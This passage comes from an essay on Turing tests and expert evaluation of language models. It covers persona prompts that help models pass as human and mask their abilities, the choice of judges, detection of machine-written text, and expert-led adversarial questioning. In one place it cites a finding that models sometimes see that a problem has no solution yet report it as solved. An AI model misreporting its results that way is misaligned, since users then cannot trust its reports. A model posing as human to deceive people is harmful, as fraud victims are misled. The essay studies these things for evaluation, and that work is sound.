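The remaining gap between 21 and 3 per cent could come from the unlimited time, the older model or more careful judges. Neither team offered a bonus for correct verdicts, so that cannot explain the gap.

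It is harder to separate the effect of the model from that of the persona, because GPT-4o never played with the persona in the 2025 games. In earlier two-party games, different personas had helped GPT-4 pass as human 54 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 77 per cent. Two-party games probably favour the machine, but these rates still suggest that GPT-4 Turbo might have fooled more than one person with a better prompt. To find out, someone would have to test both models with the same judges, with and without the persona, under both time limits.

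The two results are therefore compatible. Temtsin and colleagues showed that people can reliably identify a model of that generation in a careful game, but people might not identify GPT-4.5 in the same game if it used a persona written by people who had already tested several personas.

### A simple test and a stricter one

Rahimov and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the set-up more directly by testing one model in two versions of the test. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, has about 1/400 as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the LLaMa in Jones and Bergen's games. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

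In the simple version, the judge had two minutes with a single respondent and received 50 cents whatever the verdict. This version followed the format of "Human or Not?", a public online game from 2023. Wellyanto and colleagues report that more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats in the game and recognised bots only 60 per cent of the time.

The enhanced version was a five-minute, three-party game. The judge and the human respondent each earned another 50 cents if the judge was right. A short quiz on the instructions screened out people who had not read them. In each version, the model had a persona that called for typos, sarcasm, hesitation and the occasional emoji for some judges, and no persona for others.

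| | Judges correct, simple test | Judges correct, enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The enhanced test raised accuracy by about 25 points whether or not the model had a persona. The persona lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in both tests. The chi-squared values in the paper do not match its tables, but recalculating them from the counts still gives a statistically significant difference between the two tests, with or without the persona.

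The experiment doesn't show which change made the difference. Rahimov and colleagues attribute much of it to the second chat window, but the judges with two windows also had more time, a bonus and a quiz. The single respondent in the simple test was also always a machine, so a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored 100 per cent, whereas a judge who guessed in the enhanced test would have been right half the time.

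The model's small size is a bigger problem for their conclusion that an AI can pass an easy test and fail a robust one. In the enhanced test, it fooled 29 per cent of judges with its persona. The much larger LLaMa fooled 65 per cent of Jones and Bergen's Prolific judges in a three-party game of the same length. The bonus and the quiz may explain part of that difference, but so may the model's size. Their idea of paying judges and respondents for success is still good and worth trying on a model as capable as GPT-5.

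### The human comparison

Whether a model passes also depends on the human score it is compared with. Jones, Bergen and two colleagues report in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) that judges in a two-party test said GPT-4 was human in 54 per cent of games. This is slightly better than chance, so the model passes if chance is the standard. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) instead compares the figure with the one for real people, whom the judges accepted 67 per cent of the time, which leaves GPT-4 13 points short.

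A three-party game has no separate human rate, because the judge chooses the human whenever they don't choose the model. A dull or careless human respondent therefore raises the model's win rate, just as a better prompt does. The woman in Turing's original game tries to help the judge, but a student earning course credit may not try very hard. Jones and Bergen also gave their human respondents much less coaching than they gave the models through the persona prompt. They acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

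Rahimov and colleagues make the stronger objection that a machine should never do better than 50 per cent, because nothing can be more human than a human, and that a higher rate indicates a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem to a stranger. If two real people played against each other, one might regularly win by having a livelier personality. Judges' expectations of machines also affect their verdicts, and some chose ELIZA as the human because they did not expect an AI to be sarcastic or rude.

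Jones and Bergen are right that a win rate of 73 per cent needn't mean that anything went wrong, but it is odd to call the model indistinguishable from a person at that rate. If the judges had reversed every verdict, they would have been right in 73 per cent of games. They could evidently detect some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen mention this possibility, which is important for anyone looking for a model's weaknesses, because the transcript of a game that the model won may still contain something that distinguishes it from a person.

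### Newer models

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, appears to be the newest model to have played a three-party game with human judges. Segersven and Henttonen used it in the Finnish test, which they ran over two weeks in May 2026. Their judges had to complete at least three rounds of question and answer, and gave a provisional verdict after each.

Every participant in that test was a judge and a respondent at the same time and switched between the two roles on one screen. This design needs fewer people, but the genuine respondents had to answer one person's questions while thinking up their own for someone else, which may have made their answers shorter or less interesting. The model had no such distraction, so its chance-level result may slightly overstate how well it imitates them.

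Models from 2026 have been tested in other formats. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but language models fill all the roles. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups and judged one another, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans. Neither experiment shows whether a 2026 model would beat a person in front of a human judge, or would still need a persona to do so.

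### What a persona prompt hides

Training chatbots to be helpful gives them a recognisable style of complete sentences, tidy structure and courteous explanations, which looks suspicious in a stranger who is supposed to be chatting. Prompting the model to adopt a persona that uses slang, typos and short replies removes most of this style.

Researchers at Université Paris Cité ran a test with seven language models as judges. According to Инк, a Russian business magazine, they gave each hidden model a brief instruction to act human in some games and a detailed identity as a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet in others. The judges caught the model in only three of the 49 games with the brief instruction, because its answers were too neat and structured. They never caught a model that had the detailed identity. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) adds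 that the models with an identity averaged 39 words per answer, compared with 38 for the human volunteers. The difference between three and none could easily be chance, especially since the judges called nearly everyone human, but the change in length shows that a prompt can directly control surface features of a model's writing.

A persona also hides how much a model knows. Many people could explain a point of tax law, correct a line of computer code or name the parts of a harpsichord, but hardly anyone could do all three. A judge who asks about several unrelated subjects may therefore notice that the model knows more than any one person would. A model playing a shy teenager hides this knowledge by saying that it has no idea what a harpsichord is made of.

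Over-correctness also mostly disappears when a persona makes the model's replies short and casual. Without a persona, a model may correct a false assumption that most people would let pass, or give an exact figure where a person would say "a few".

A persona that gives short, casual answers also leaves little room for real mistakes. A respondent who answers every question in four words commits to almost nothing, and a judge who asks for an explanation may get only a joke or a noncommittal reply. The persona then hides gaps in the model's understanding that the judge's questions would have exposed. This helps the model pass but makes its weaknesses harder to diagnose.

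A persona can also make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a judge gives the model Turing's sum, 34957 plus 70764, and it replies that it is terrible at maths. The judge cannot tell whether the model is unable to add or is following its instructions. If the same model answers correctly without the persona, it was probably following its instructions. If it fails both times, the model itself is much more likely to have a weakness. Even then, a prompt that demands very short replies may stop a model from working through a problem it could otherwise solve.

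If researchers run the game only without a persona, judges may recognise the model's chatbot style in the first reply and stop looking, so the transcript will reveal little else about the model. With a persona, judges have to find other signs. A researcher who wants to find weaknesses therefore has good reason to put the same questions to the model with and without a persona, using different judges for each condition so that nobody recognises the model from an earlier game. A model could also write its own persona, which would test whether it can work out what seems human without being told.

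## Who should judge: lay people, insiders and people who know the models

Jones and Bergen recruited students and paid online workers as judges, while Collins and Evans recruited blind people and physicists. Rathi, Bergen and Jones point out in *Judging the Judges* (2025) that a Turing test evaluates the judge as well as the machine. A good judge needs an accurate idea of how both people and machines answer. Most people have far more practice with people than with machines, and the organisers of the first Loebner contest deliberately looked for such judges.

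### The first Loebner contest

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest from 1991 to 2019 for programs that imitate people in conversation. Hugh Loebner founded it, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who had been a referee, described and criticised it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The organisers advertised for judges in a newspaper, asking for little more than typing ability, then interviewed the applicants and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". Ten judges talked with six programs and two humans, for about seven minutes each. Every program and human had a single topic, such as Burgundy wine or women's clothing. The judges had to keep to that topic and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". To decide what counted as trickery, the organisers and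 referees considered what someone might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket.

The organisers added these restrictions because they thought no program had a chance in an open conversation. Each judge ranked all eight respondents from least to most human and drew a line between the machines and the people. On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs, but five of the ten judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. The Computer Museum's report (1992) was titled *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test*.

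Shieber was not impressed by the programs, which relied on ELIZA's old tricks, such as repeating the judge's sentence with the pronouns swapped. He wrote that computer experts could readily pick out the programs. For example, Weintraub's program once copied a judge's "aren't you?" into its own question, where it made no sense.

After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber told him the rules forbade this, he suggested asking the same question several times, which was also forbidden. More than thirty years later, typing nonsense was one of the two most accurate approaches in Jones and Bergen's games. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to overestimate existing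 programs.

An expert under the same rules would also have had trouble, so it is hard to say how much the judges' inexperience contributed to the result. The judges also weren't completely new to chatbots, since they had tried ELIZA during their interviews. More than one expected the contestants to be better than they were.

The judges also made mistakes about the humans. Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, answered questions about Shakespeare, and Shieber records that three judges took her for a computer. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two. At least one judge thought no human could know so much about the subject. A judge who called Clay a machine also had to call some program human, because the organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans and technical trouble had reduced the number to exactly two.

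### Three kinds of expertise

A judge can know the subject of the conversation, belong to the group the imitator claims to be part of, or know from experience how language models write and fail. A Shakespeare scholar could have told whether Clay's answers were correct. Someone who regularly met other Shakespeare enthusiasts would have known how much they can recite from memory, and probably wouldn't have found her knowledge suspicious. A programmer who had studied ELIZA would have looked for copied phrases.

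One person may have all of this expertise, but often doesn't. A blind judge can recognise a sighted imitator without studying eye medicine, and an eye surgeon may know very little about how blind people cook dinner.

Knowledge of the subject can even help the machine. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues tested PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. They gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the program. Shieber attributes this to the choice of a paranoid patient. Paranoid people often give unresponsive or irrelevant answers, so the program's failures to understand a question looked like symptoms. The topic of Weintraub's program in 1991, "whimsical conversation", excused such answers in a similar way. Psychiatrists who knew how PARRY worked might have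 checked whether single words in a question were triggering its replies.

### The best judges or ordinary ones

A model is distinguishable from people if anyone can consistently tell them apart, so a diligent Turing test uses the judges who are best able to do so. The same reasoning applies to an example in one of Cicero's dialogues, where Lucullus argues that eggs look alike to most people but not to the poultry farmers of Delos. If the farmers are reliably right, the eggs must differ, even if most people can't see it. Jones and Bergen suggest a version of such a test when they propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anybody can reliably tell people from AI.

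Lay judges' beliefs about chatbots also change over time. A model might pass this year because most people still think chatbots can't write slang, then fail next year with the same prompt because people have learned that they can. Results from experts who already know what models can do depend less on what the public has learned, although experts' knowledge goes out of date too.

Cicero replied that the farmers' skill hardly supports Lucullus if few people can acquire it. The same point is the best argument for lay judges. Turing made his forecast about an average judge, and someone worried about fraud wants to know whether ordinary people would notice that a machine is writing to them, because a linguist's ability to spot the deception does not help a man who receives a message from a supposed grandson.

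For that purpose, even a game with lay judges is probably too easy for the humans, because they know that one respondent is a machine and are trying to find it. A fraudster's victim has no such warning. Many people also read machine-written messages in conversations they don't take part in, such as those on social media. Rathi and colleagues imitated this situation by asking 50 people to read transcripts of two-party games that others had played. These readers judged GPT-4o to be human 84 per cent of the time when it used a casual persona that made spelling mistakes, compared with only 73 per cent for real people.

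Lay judges are a poor choice for finding a model's weaknesses, though, because they may miss a bad answer if they don't know what a good one looks like.

### The demand for a harder judge

A defender of AI might object that a model can never finish a diligent Turing test, because whenever it passes, a sceptic can ask for a more skilled judge. This objection is fair when people choose the judges after seeing the result. But people who want the machine to win can also benefit from choosing the judges. Shieber notes that the Loebner organisers' selection method further protected against overly sophisticated judges.

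The remedy is to specify the judges' population before the game and report the results for each population separately. Jones and Bergen did this with their students and Prolific workers. LLaMa's overall win rate with a persona was 56 per cent, but the rates for the two groups differed by about 20 points. If AI researchers later identified LLaMa as the machine every time, the earlier results would still be true of the judges who took part.

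Naming the judges in advance also prevents organisers from mistaking luck for skill. If all 284 of Jones and Bergen's participants had guessed at random in each of their four games, about 18 would have been right every time and looked like experts. Organisers who pick out experts from the results therefore have to test them on new games.

In one experiment, people who read transcripts were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations, but the two groups came from different populations. When Rathi and colleagues later drew both groups from the same population, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent advantage of live questioning may therefore have been a difference between the groups of people.

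### Climbers and programmers as judges

The Cardiff games used judges who belonged to the group being imitated, and *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) did the same with a language model. In the pilot study, rock climbers tried to tell a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4 by asking whatever they thought would help. The model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation and fell short only on the experience of climbing with a human body, including fear and the discipline of training.

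This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's games, where questions about human experience were among the least effective. The judges may have differed in how well they could assess the answers. Suppose a judge asks what frightens the respondent on a familiar climbing route. A model could describe a racing heart and the need to breathe slowly. A climber might say that the hardest move doesn't bother her because she would fall into empty air, but that she hates the easy ground above it, where she could hit a ledge. Another climber would recognise her answer as typical of climbers, but a lay judge might prefer the model's because it sounds more emotional.

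The models and questions also differed between the studies, so this explanation needs a direct test. Non-climbers could judge the same transcripts, and if they did as well as the climbers, being a climber would not explain the result. The finding also comes from a pilot with an old model. Climbers write a good deal about fear, and a newer model might have learned to talk about it more convincingly.

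Segersven has since developed the format into a classroom and workplace exercise. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* (Segersven and Mannila, 2025) argues that practitioners make good judges because they can decide for themselves which knowledge matters in their work. In one example from the paper, a game between professional programmers and a model, the judge asked what the respondents do when they get stuck on a task. The model listed sensible steps, from checking the error messages to asking colleagues. The human programmer said that it depended on the problem, and that when really stuck they would ask whichever colleague seemed likely to know about it.

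The judge correctly chose the human for two reasons. Programming problems vary too much for an honest answer to be so straightforward, which a programmer knows from work, and the model's answer read like a list, which anyone familiar with chatbots might have noticed. Segersven and Mannila present the exchange as an example of a judge using programming experience, but researchers need the judge's written reasons to tell how much that experience contributed, because the verdict alone doesn't show it.

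Membership probably helps most in groups whose members talk to each other a lot. Segersven and Henttonen say that effective judging requires an active group with a shared language and shared ideas of competence. Left-handed people, for example, share a trait but no particular way of talking about it, so they might be no better than anyone else at catching a model that claims to be left-handed. The group can also be a single person, whose friends are then the natural judges. A common background doesn't guarantee that judges will catch the model, since Jones and Bergen's students still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students as the human in 69 per cent of games.

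Insiders can also rely on the wrong signs, such as the language mistakes they expect from outsiders. Segersven and Henttonen note that local language had been the most reliable clue in games with human outsiders, but it misled their Finnish judges because the model could write colloquial Finnish.

### When subject knowledge is not enough

Academics and doctors often cannot tell whether a machine wrote a text, even on a subject they know thoroughly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes several small studies that show this. Eight spine surgeons and trainees could not distinguish machine-written personal statements from those of human applicants. Eight experienced reviewers of shoulder and elbow surgery research had difficulty with abstracts from their own field. In a larger study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of machine-written academic texts and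 64 per cent of human ones, only slightly better than chance. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a similar result for reviewers of research on human-computer interaction.

The surgeons' knowledge of spines gave them hardly anything to check, because a personal statement contains few medical claims. An abstract contains more, but the reviewers could not ask its author follow-up questions, such as what happened to the patients who dropped out. Such studies therefore underestimate what a subject expert might do in a live game, but they do show that subject knowledge doesn't automatically make someone good at recognising machine-written prose.

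### People who write with language models

Experience with models had a much larger effect in a study of non-fiction articles, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers took articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines and had a model write a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. Freelancers then read the articles in batches of 60, half of them machine-written. For each article, they judged whether a person or a model had written it, marked the passages they found revealing and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

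Four of the first five readers did not use language models for writing, and they did little better than chance. They caught 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but also flagged about 52 per cent of the human ones. The fifth, who edited model-written text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Together, the five experts caught 93 per cent of the machine-written articles in the same set and rarely flagged a human one. They went on to read four new batches, so luck in the first round does not explain their success. This table gives the percentage of machine-written articles that each reader caught.

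| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to avoid the experts' clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Expert 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
| Expert 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| Expert 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expert 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority of the five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Average of four non-experts | 57 | – | – | – | – |

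The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one article in 300, partly because the experts noticed different things. One looked for names that models overuse, another considered whether quotations sounded natural, and another considered how an article flowed. However, a judge in an imitation game usually works alone, and individual experts caught 87 per cent of the machine-written articles on average. They also wrongly flagged some human articles, including 30 per cent of those in the Claude batch for Expert 2.

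The non-experts thought that fancy words and a neutral tone were signs of a machine, and that people wrote more grammatically than models. The experts knew which particular words models overuse, and that human writers make more grammatical errors than models. The non-experts rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, close to the experts' 4.4, so organisers can't find good judges by asking applicants how sure they are.

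Experience with one model does not always carry over to the next. Expert 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, which helps explain the weaker result in the Claude batch. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used plenty of both. Persona prompts encourage the same mistake in Turing tests. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro are now old models, and the same five people might do worse with models from 2026.

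Catching a machine in this way also reveals little about what it fails to understand, because an expert can recognise a model by its frequent use of the word "testament" without learning whether its account of the subject is any good. More than half of the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary, and about a third mentioned sentence structure. Factual accuracy seemed to matter so little to their decisions that Russell and colleagues did not investigate it.

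### Why familiarity does not always help

Judges who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate than other judges in either of Jones and Bergen's 2025 groups. Rathi and colleagues also found no such effect among their readers. In Finland, 55 of the 66 people who registered for Segersven and Henttonen's test said they used language models, 12 of them daily, but the 36 who completed it performed at chance.

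One explanation is that these surveys measured the wrong kind of experience. Some of the non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study also used language models, but not for writing. Someone who edits a model's drafts all day has to notice their flaws, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes does not. A survey question about frequency of use would put both people in the same category.

The length and style of the text probably matter as well. The experts had whole articles to examine, whereas the persona in Jones and Bergen's games kept most replies under five words. A reply like "not much hbu" has little sentence structure to examine. An expert editor in a live game might first have to get the respondent to write at length, and a refusal could come from a model following its persona or a student who doesn't feel like it.

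Brief training is unlikely to close the gap. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training people to recognise text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, raised their accuracy only to about 55 per cent. Russell and colleagues compiled their experts' clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, which still detected only 1 of the 30 articles by o1-pro in the hardest batch. People might use the guidebook better than GPT-4o did, but the result suggests that the experts know more than they managed to write down.

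Two studies differ on whether familiarity with fake news makes people better judges. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers as a whole could not distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, but those who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate. The correlation was 0.35, so familiarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that such familiarity made people more suspicious but hardly any more accurate. Both studies relied on self-reports, and neither compared lay people with recruited experts.

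As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a live three-party game in which expert and lay judges question the same model. The climbing game would be a good first test. Climbers, editors who work with model-written text, and people with neither background could each question the same model and the same pool of climbers, and earn a bonus for correct verdicts. If the editors caught the model more often but the climbers found more faults in its answers, organisers would have a reason to pair climbers with editors as judges.

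## Pairing subject experts with people who understand the system

A climber can recognise a bad answer about fear while climbing, and an editor of machine-written text can often tell that a model wrote it, but they may not know why the model answered as it did. The model may have drawn on a climbing forum, searched the web before replying, or followed an instruction that the judge can't see. Someone who knows how the product works can check for these causes but may not recognise a bad answer about climbing. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so a subject expert can work with someone who knows the product.

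### What each partner does

Collins and Thorne (2026) describe this combination as their method in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins is the sociologist who passed as a physicist, and Simon Thorne is a computer scientist. They use their knowledge of people to look for the limits of language models, and their knowledge of the models to show how a model could give a human-like answer without reaching it as a human would.

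The subject expert devises questions that textbooks don't answer. Collins and Thorne give an example from the early days of a type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser tended to mount the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode, as that group did. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential, but people could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered. A question about where to put the capacitor would then have separated insiders from people who had only read about the laser. The explanation is now in print, so the question would no longer work, and an expert has to find something that people in the field currently talk about but have not written down.

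The expert also notices when a fluent answer is wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers watched experts test a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. The experts were strict about numbers, tables and mathematics, and some worried about errors believable enough to mislead readers. But most did not check whether the citations were accurate. A partner who knew that language models sometimes invent references would probably have suggested checking them.

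The partner who understands the system asks where a correct answer came from. Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model correctly said no. A doctor could confirm the answer but could not tell whether the models had absorbed the consensus from published text or their developers had adjusted them to reject the claim. Collins and Thorne allow for both explanations. But most people who know that vaccines don't cause autism also learned it from others and have never examined the data, so asking about vaccines doesn't distinguish models from people.

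A good answer can also come from text that the testers supplied. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested whether a model could find a bug planted in each of five short pieces of code. In the first run, the description that came with the code stated the convention that the code broke, so the model could find the bug by comparing the two, without knowing anything about the field. Across the experiments, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, partly because some fields' conventions were much more obscure than others'.

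When an answer is wrong, the same partner asks whether the fault lies in the model, the question or the product built around the model. Companies often add their own instructions to a conversation where users can't see them, and many products can search the web. A pair can use simple checks to narrow down the explanation:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The model is repeating published text | Ask about something that the expert knows but nobody has published |
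| The model found the answer on the web | Repeat the question with web search switched off |
| Hidden instructions shaped the answer | Question the same model through the developer's programming interface, without the product's instructions |
| The wording of the question misled the model | Ask for the same knowledge in different words |
| The answer was a fluke | Repeat the question in several new conversations |

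Published text is the hardest explanation to rule out, because outsiders rarely know exactly what a model's training data contain. The expert may also be wrong that something has never been written down.

### An impossible detection

Collins and Thorne then worked with two physicists, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, and a company director, Paul Newbury. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt they gave to a panel of models about an event that could not have happened. They told the models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling towards each other, and that astronomers were now searching for the expected burst of light and other radiation. They asked each model to write up the finding for a physics journal.

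One planted error is the mass of the neutron star. A neutron star heavier than about 2.5 solar masses would collapse into a black hole.

The other error is the claim that LIGO detected the pair. Two orbiting objects give off gravitational waves whose frequency rises as they get closer, and the spirals of heavier pairs end at lower frequencies. For a total of 1,010 solar masses, the spiral ends at roughly 4 hertz, but LIGO has very little sensitivity below about 10 hertz. LIGO's scientists work out the masses by matching a signal against a bank of calculated waveforms, and the bank would not include this pair's waveform because its frequency is too low.

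Only one or two of the models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected the pair. Collins and colleagues don't say how many models they asked, so we can't calculate a failure rate. The prompt arguably contains a third error, which they don't list. A black hole of 1,000 solar masses would swallow a neutron star whole, so astronomers would have little reason to expect a burst of light. A marker would have needed to know the physics to give a model the partial credit it deserved for objecting to the burst.

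Collins wrote the prompt himself, using what he had learned from talking with physicists. In another question, he asked whether the detectors could pick up a "breathing" wave, which expands and contracts symmetrically. Most answers were bland descriptions of how such detectors work. Some were bizarre to anyone familiar with the experiment, because nobody can turn the huge detectors to face a wave or know in advance when one will arrive.

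A partner who understands the system would also ask whether the model could have recognized the detection as impossible. The prompt was for a journal article, not a judgment of whether the finding was plausible, so a model that could state the mass limit correctly might still have written the article. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models sometimes notice that an engineering problem has no solution but still report it as solved. To find out whether something similar happened here, the pair could start a new conversation and ask how heavy a neutron star can be. A correct answer would show that the model has the knowledge but failed to use it or mention it. That would still be a serious fault in an assistant that writes scientific papers, but developers would have to fix it differently from a gap in knowledge.

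The test also had no genuine respondent. A gravitational-wave physicist would surely object to a neutron star of 10 solar masses, but physicists from other fields might not. Giving them the same request would show how difficult it was. Collins and colleagues concede that writing such prompts takes a lot of expertise and that the models' failures are perhaps not so surprising.

### The physicists' marks

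In the main part of the study, Grote and Sutton set five questions about the fine structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism, and six about gravitational waves. They put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and to a version of it that Thorne and Newbury had configured to rely on fringe physics papers. The two physicists then marked every answer out of ten for correctness. These were their marks on gravitational waves:

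| Question | GPT-5.1 | Version relying on fringe papers |
|---|---|---|
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
| What are they? | 7 and 9 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Can anyone detect them? | 8 and 9 | 1 and 2 |
| Has anyone detected them? | 7 and 6 | 2 and 1 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8 and 10 | 2 and 1 |

GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on the fine structure constant. Both physicists gave zero to the configured version's answer, which included the claim that the constant follows from the best way of packing spheres.

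The study needed both physicists and people who understood the system. Collins and colleagues write that the non-physicists among them could not have distinguished the good answers from the fringe ones without help, because both were fluent and detailed. The physicists could tell that an answer was wrong, but a physicist who didn't know how the configured version had been set up might have concluded that GPT-5.1 knows almost nothing about gravitational waves. The underlying model was the same in both cases, and its low marks came from the configuration, which a user would not see.

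The only two markers were co-authors of the paper who had also written the questions and selected the fringe papers. Collins and colleagues don't report blinding them to which version had written each answer. Blinding might not have helped much, since a physicist can easily spot an answer based on fringe papers, and a gap of about six points is too large to blame on biased marking. Smaller differences are much less reliable. For example, the two physicists gave scores of 6 and 10 to GPT-5.1's answer that the fine structure constant had no explanation yet but probably follows from a deeper theory.

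The study could also have mixed in some answers by physicists, as Collins's 2015 test did, to see whether experts would score about 8 on average, like GPT-5.1. The questions were very basic. Good marks on whether gravitational waves exist show that the model knows the established physics, but not whether it could answer a question that only people in the field would think to ask.

### Quiz writers who saw the model's guesses

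Software can do part of the job of the partner who understands the system. For *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited writers from Quizbowl, an American quiz competition for schools and universities. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph that starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As the writers typed, the screen showed the computer's five best guesses and highlighted the words the computer had relied on. The writers tried to make the computer answer wrongly, or as late as possible, while keeping the question fair for people.

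In one example, the answer is the composer Johannes Brahms, and the first draft mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the theme for a set of variations. The computer answers correctly almost at once. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article and replaces the name with his job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The computer then guesses Chopin. When the writer adds the English title of the variations, the computer answers Brahms again, so the writer gives the title in German.

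In this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Experienced players answered 90 per cent of a sample of them correctly, compared with 84 per cent of ordinary championship questions, so the new questions were no harder for people, but computers did much worse on them. One program's accuracy fell from 54 to 32 per cent, although the writers had never seen its guesses. Another program had beaten a team of experts by 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions, but lost to a comparable team by 300 to 30 on the new ones.

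Several writers said the most useful thing they learned was which clues were stock clues, meaning ones that many questions reuse. One had written about the Congress of Vienna and mentioned that Kraków became a free city, without realising how often other questions used that fact. A writer can know the history of the Congress without knowing how often a fact appears in a computer's training data, so in a pair, the partner who understands the system would have to supply that information.

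Some weaknesses appeared in only one type of program. Questions written to fool a program that searched for matching text also fooled neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, but those written to fool a neural network barely affected the search program. A pair that finds a fault in one model should therefore try the same question on others before calling it a weakness of language models in general.

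Wallace and colleagues had no comparison group of writers who tried to fool the computer without seeing its guesses. Their writers were skilled and could win prizes, so they might have written many of the same questions without seeing the guesses.

These programs were much simpler than today's language models, and later models did better on the questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, compared how people and ten models from 2020 to 2024 performed on four sets of trick questions. To score the questions, they took the margin by which a skilled person's chance of answering correctly exceeded a skilled model's. They divided it by one plus a measure of disagreement among the best human players, then multiplied the result by one plus a measure of how well the question separates strong respondents from weak ones. A positive score means the questions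 still favour people.

The Wallace questions scored highest of the four sets in 2020, but their score fell sharply over the next four years. With all ten models included, they scored 0.13, while Sung and colleagues' own set scored highest, at 0.31. The other two sets had fallen below zero, which means models did better on them than people. One question in Sung and colleagues' set asked for the president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS, and GPT-4 answered "Russia" instead of "Putin".

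The measure of disagreement is needed because a model can fail a question simply because the question is flawed. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two defensible answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. Sung and colleagues found that paid online workers often wrote ambiguous questions, so they used experienced trivia writers and editors instead. Even then, only 182 of the 399 questions remained after editing and the players' objections. Subject experts therefore have to check the questions as carefully as the answers.

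### Finding failures and counting them

A pair that looks for failures will probably find some, but readers learn little from them about how often the model fails. If a pair tries 400 questions and publishes the four worst answers, readers can't tell whether the model failed four times or a hundred. With a complete record, the pair could report how many of their questions the model got wrong, but these questions would still be much harder than the ones people normally ask.

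Complaints from ordinary users have the opposite bias. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected users' notes on how well models had served them. Only one note reported missing or poor sources; its writer had asked for 25 sources and found four useful. The paper concludes that such failures are almost certainly more common, because people who accept an answer without checking it have nothing to report.

Researchers could estimate how often a model fails by having experts mark all its answers to a random sample of real questions, but this takes a lot of expert time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a shortage of specialists can hold up testing, and it recommends turning each session with an expert into test questions and model answers that others can reuse. Reuse saves time, but a question that textbooks don't cover may become a weaker test if its answer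 gets into the next model's training data.

A targeted search is still the better way to show that a weakness exists. If an assistant reports an impossible detection in just one paper, its users have reason to check its other papers, even if they don't know the exact failure rate.

### Critics who choose their own cases

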